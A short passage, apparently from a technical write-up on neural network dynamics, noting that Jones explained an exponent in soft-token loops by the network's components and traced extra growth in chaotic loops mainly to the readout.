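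Stability can likewise be something to explain. Jones explained the exponent in the soft-token loops in terms of the network's parts, tracing the extra growth in chaotic loops mainly to the readout.
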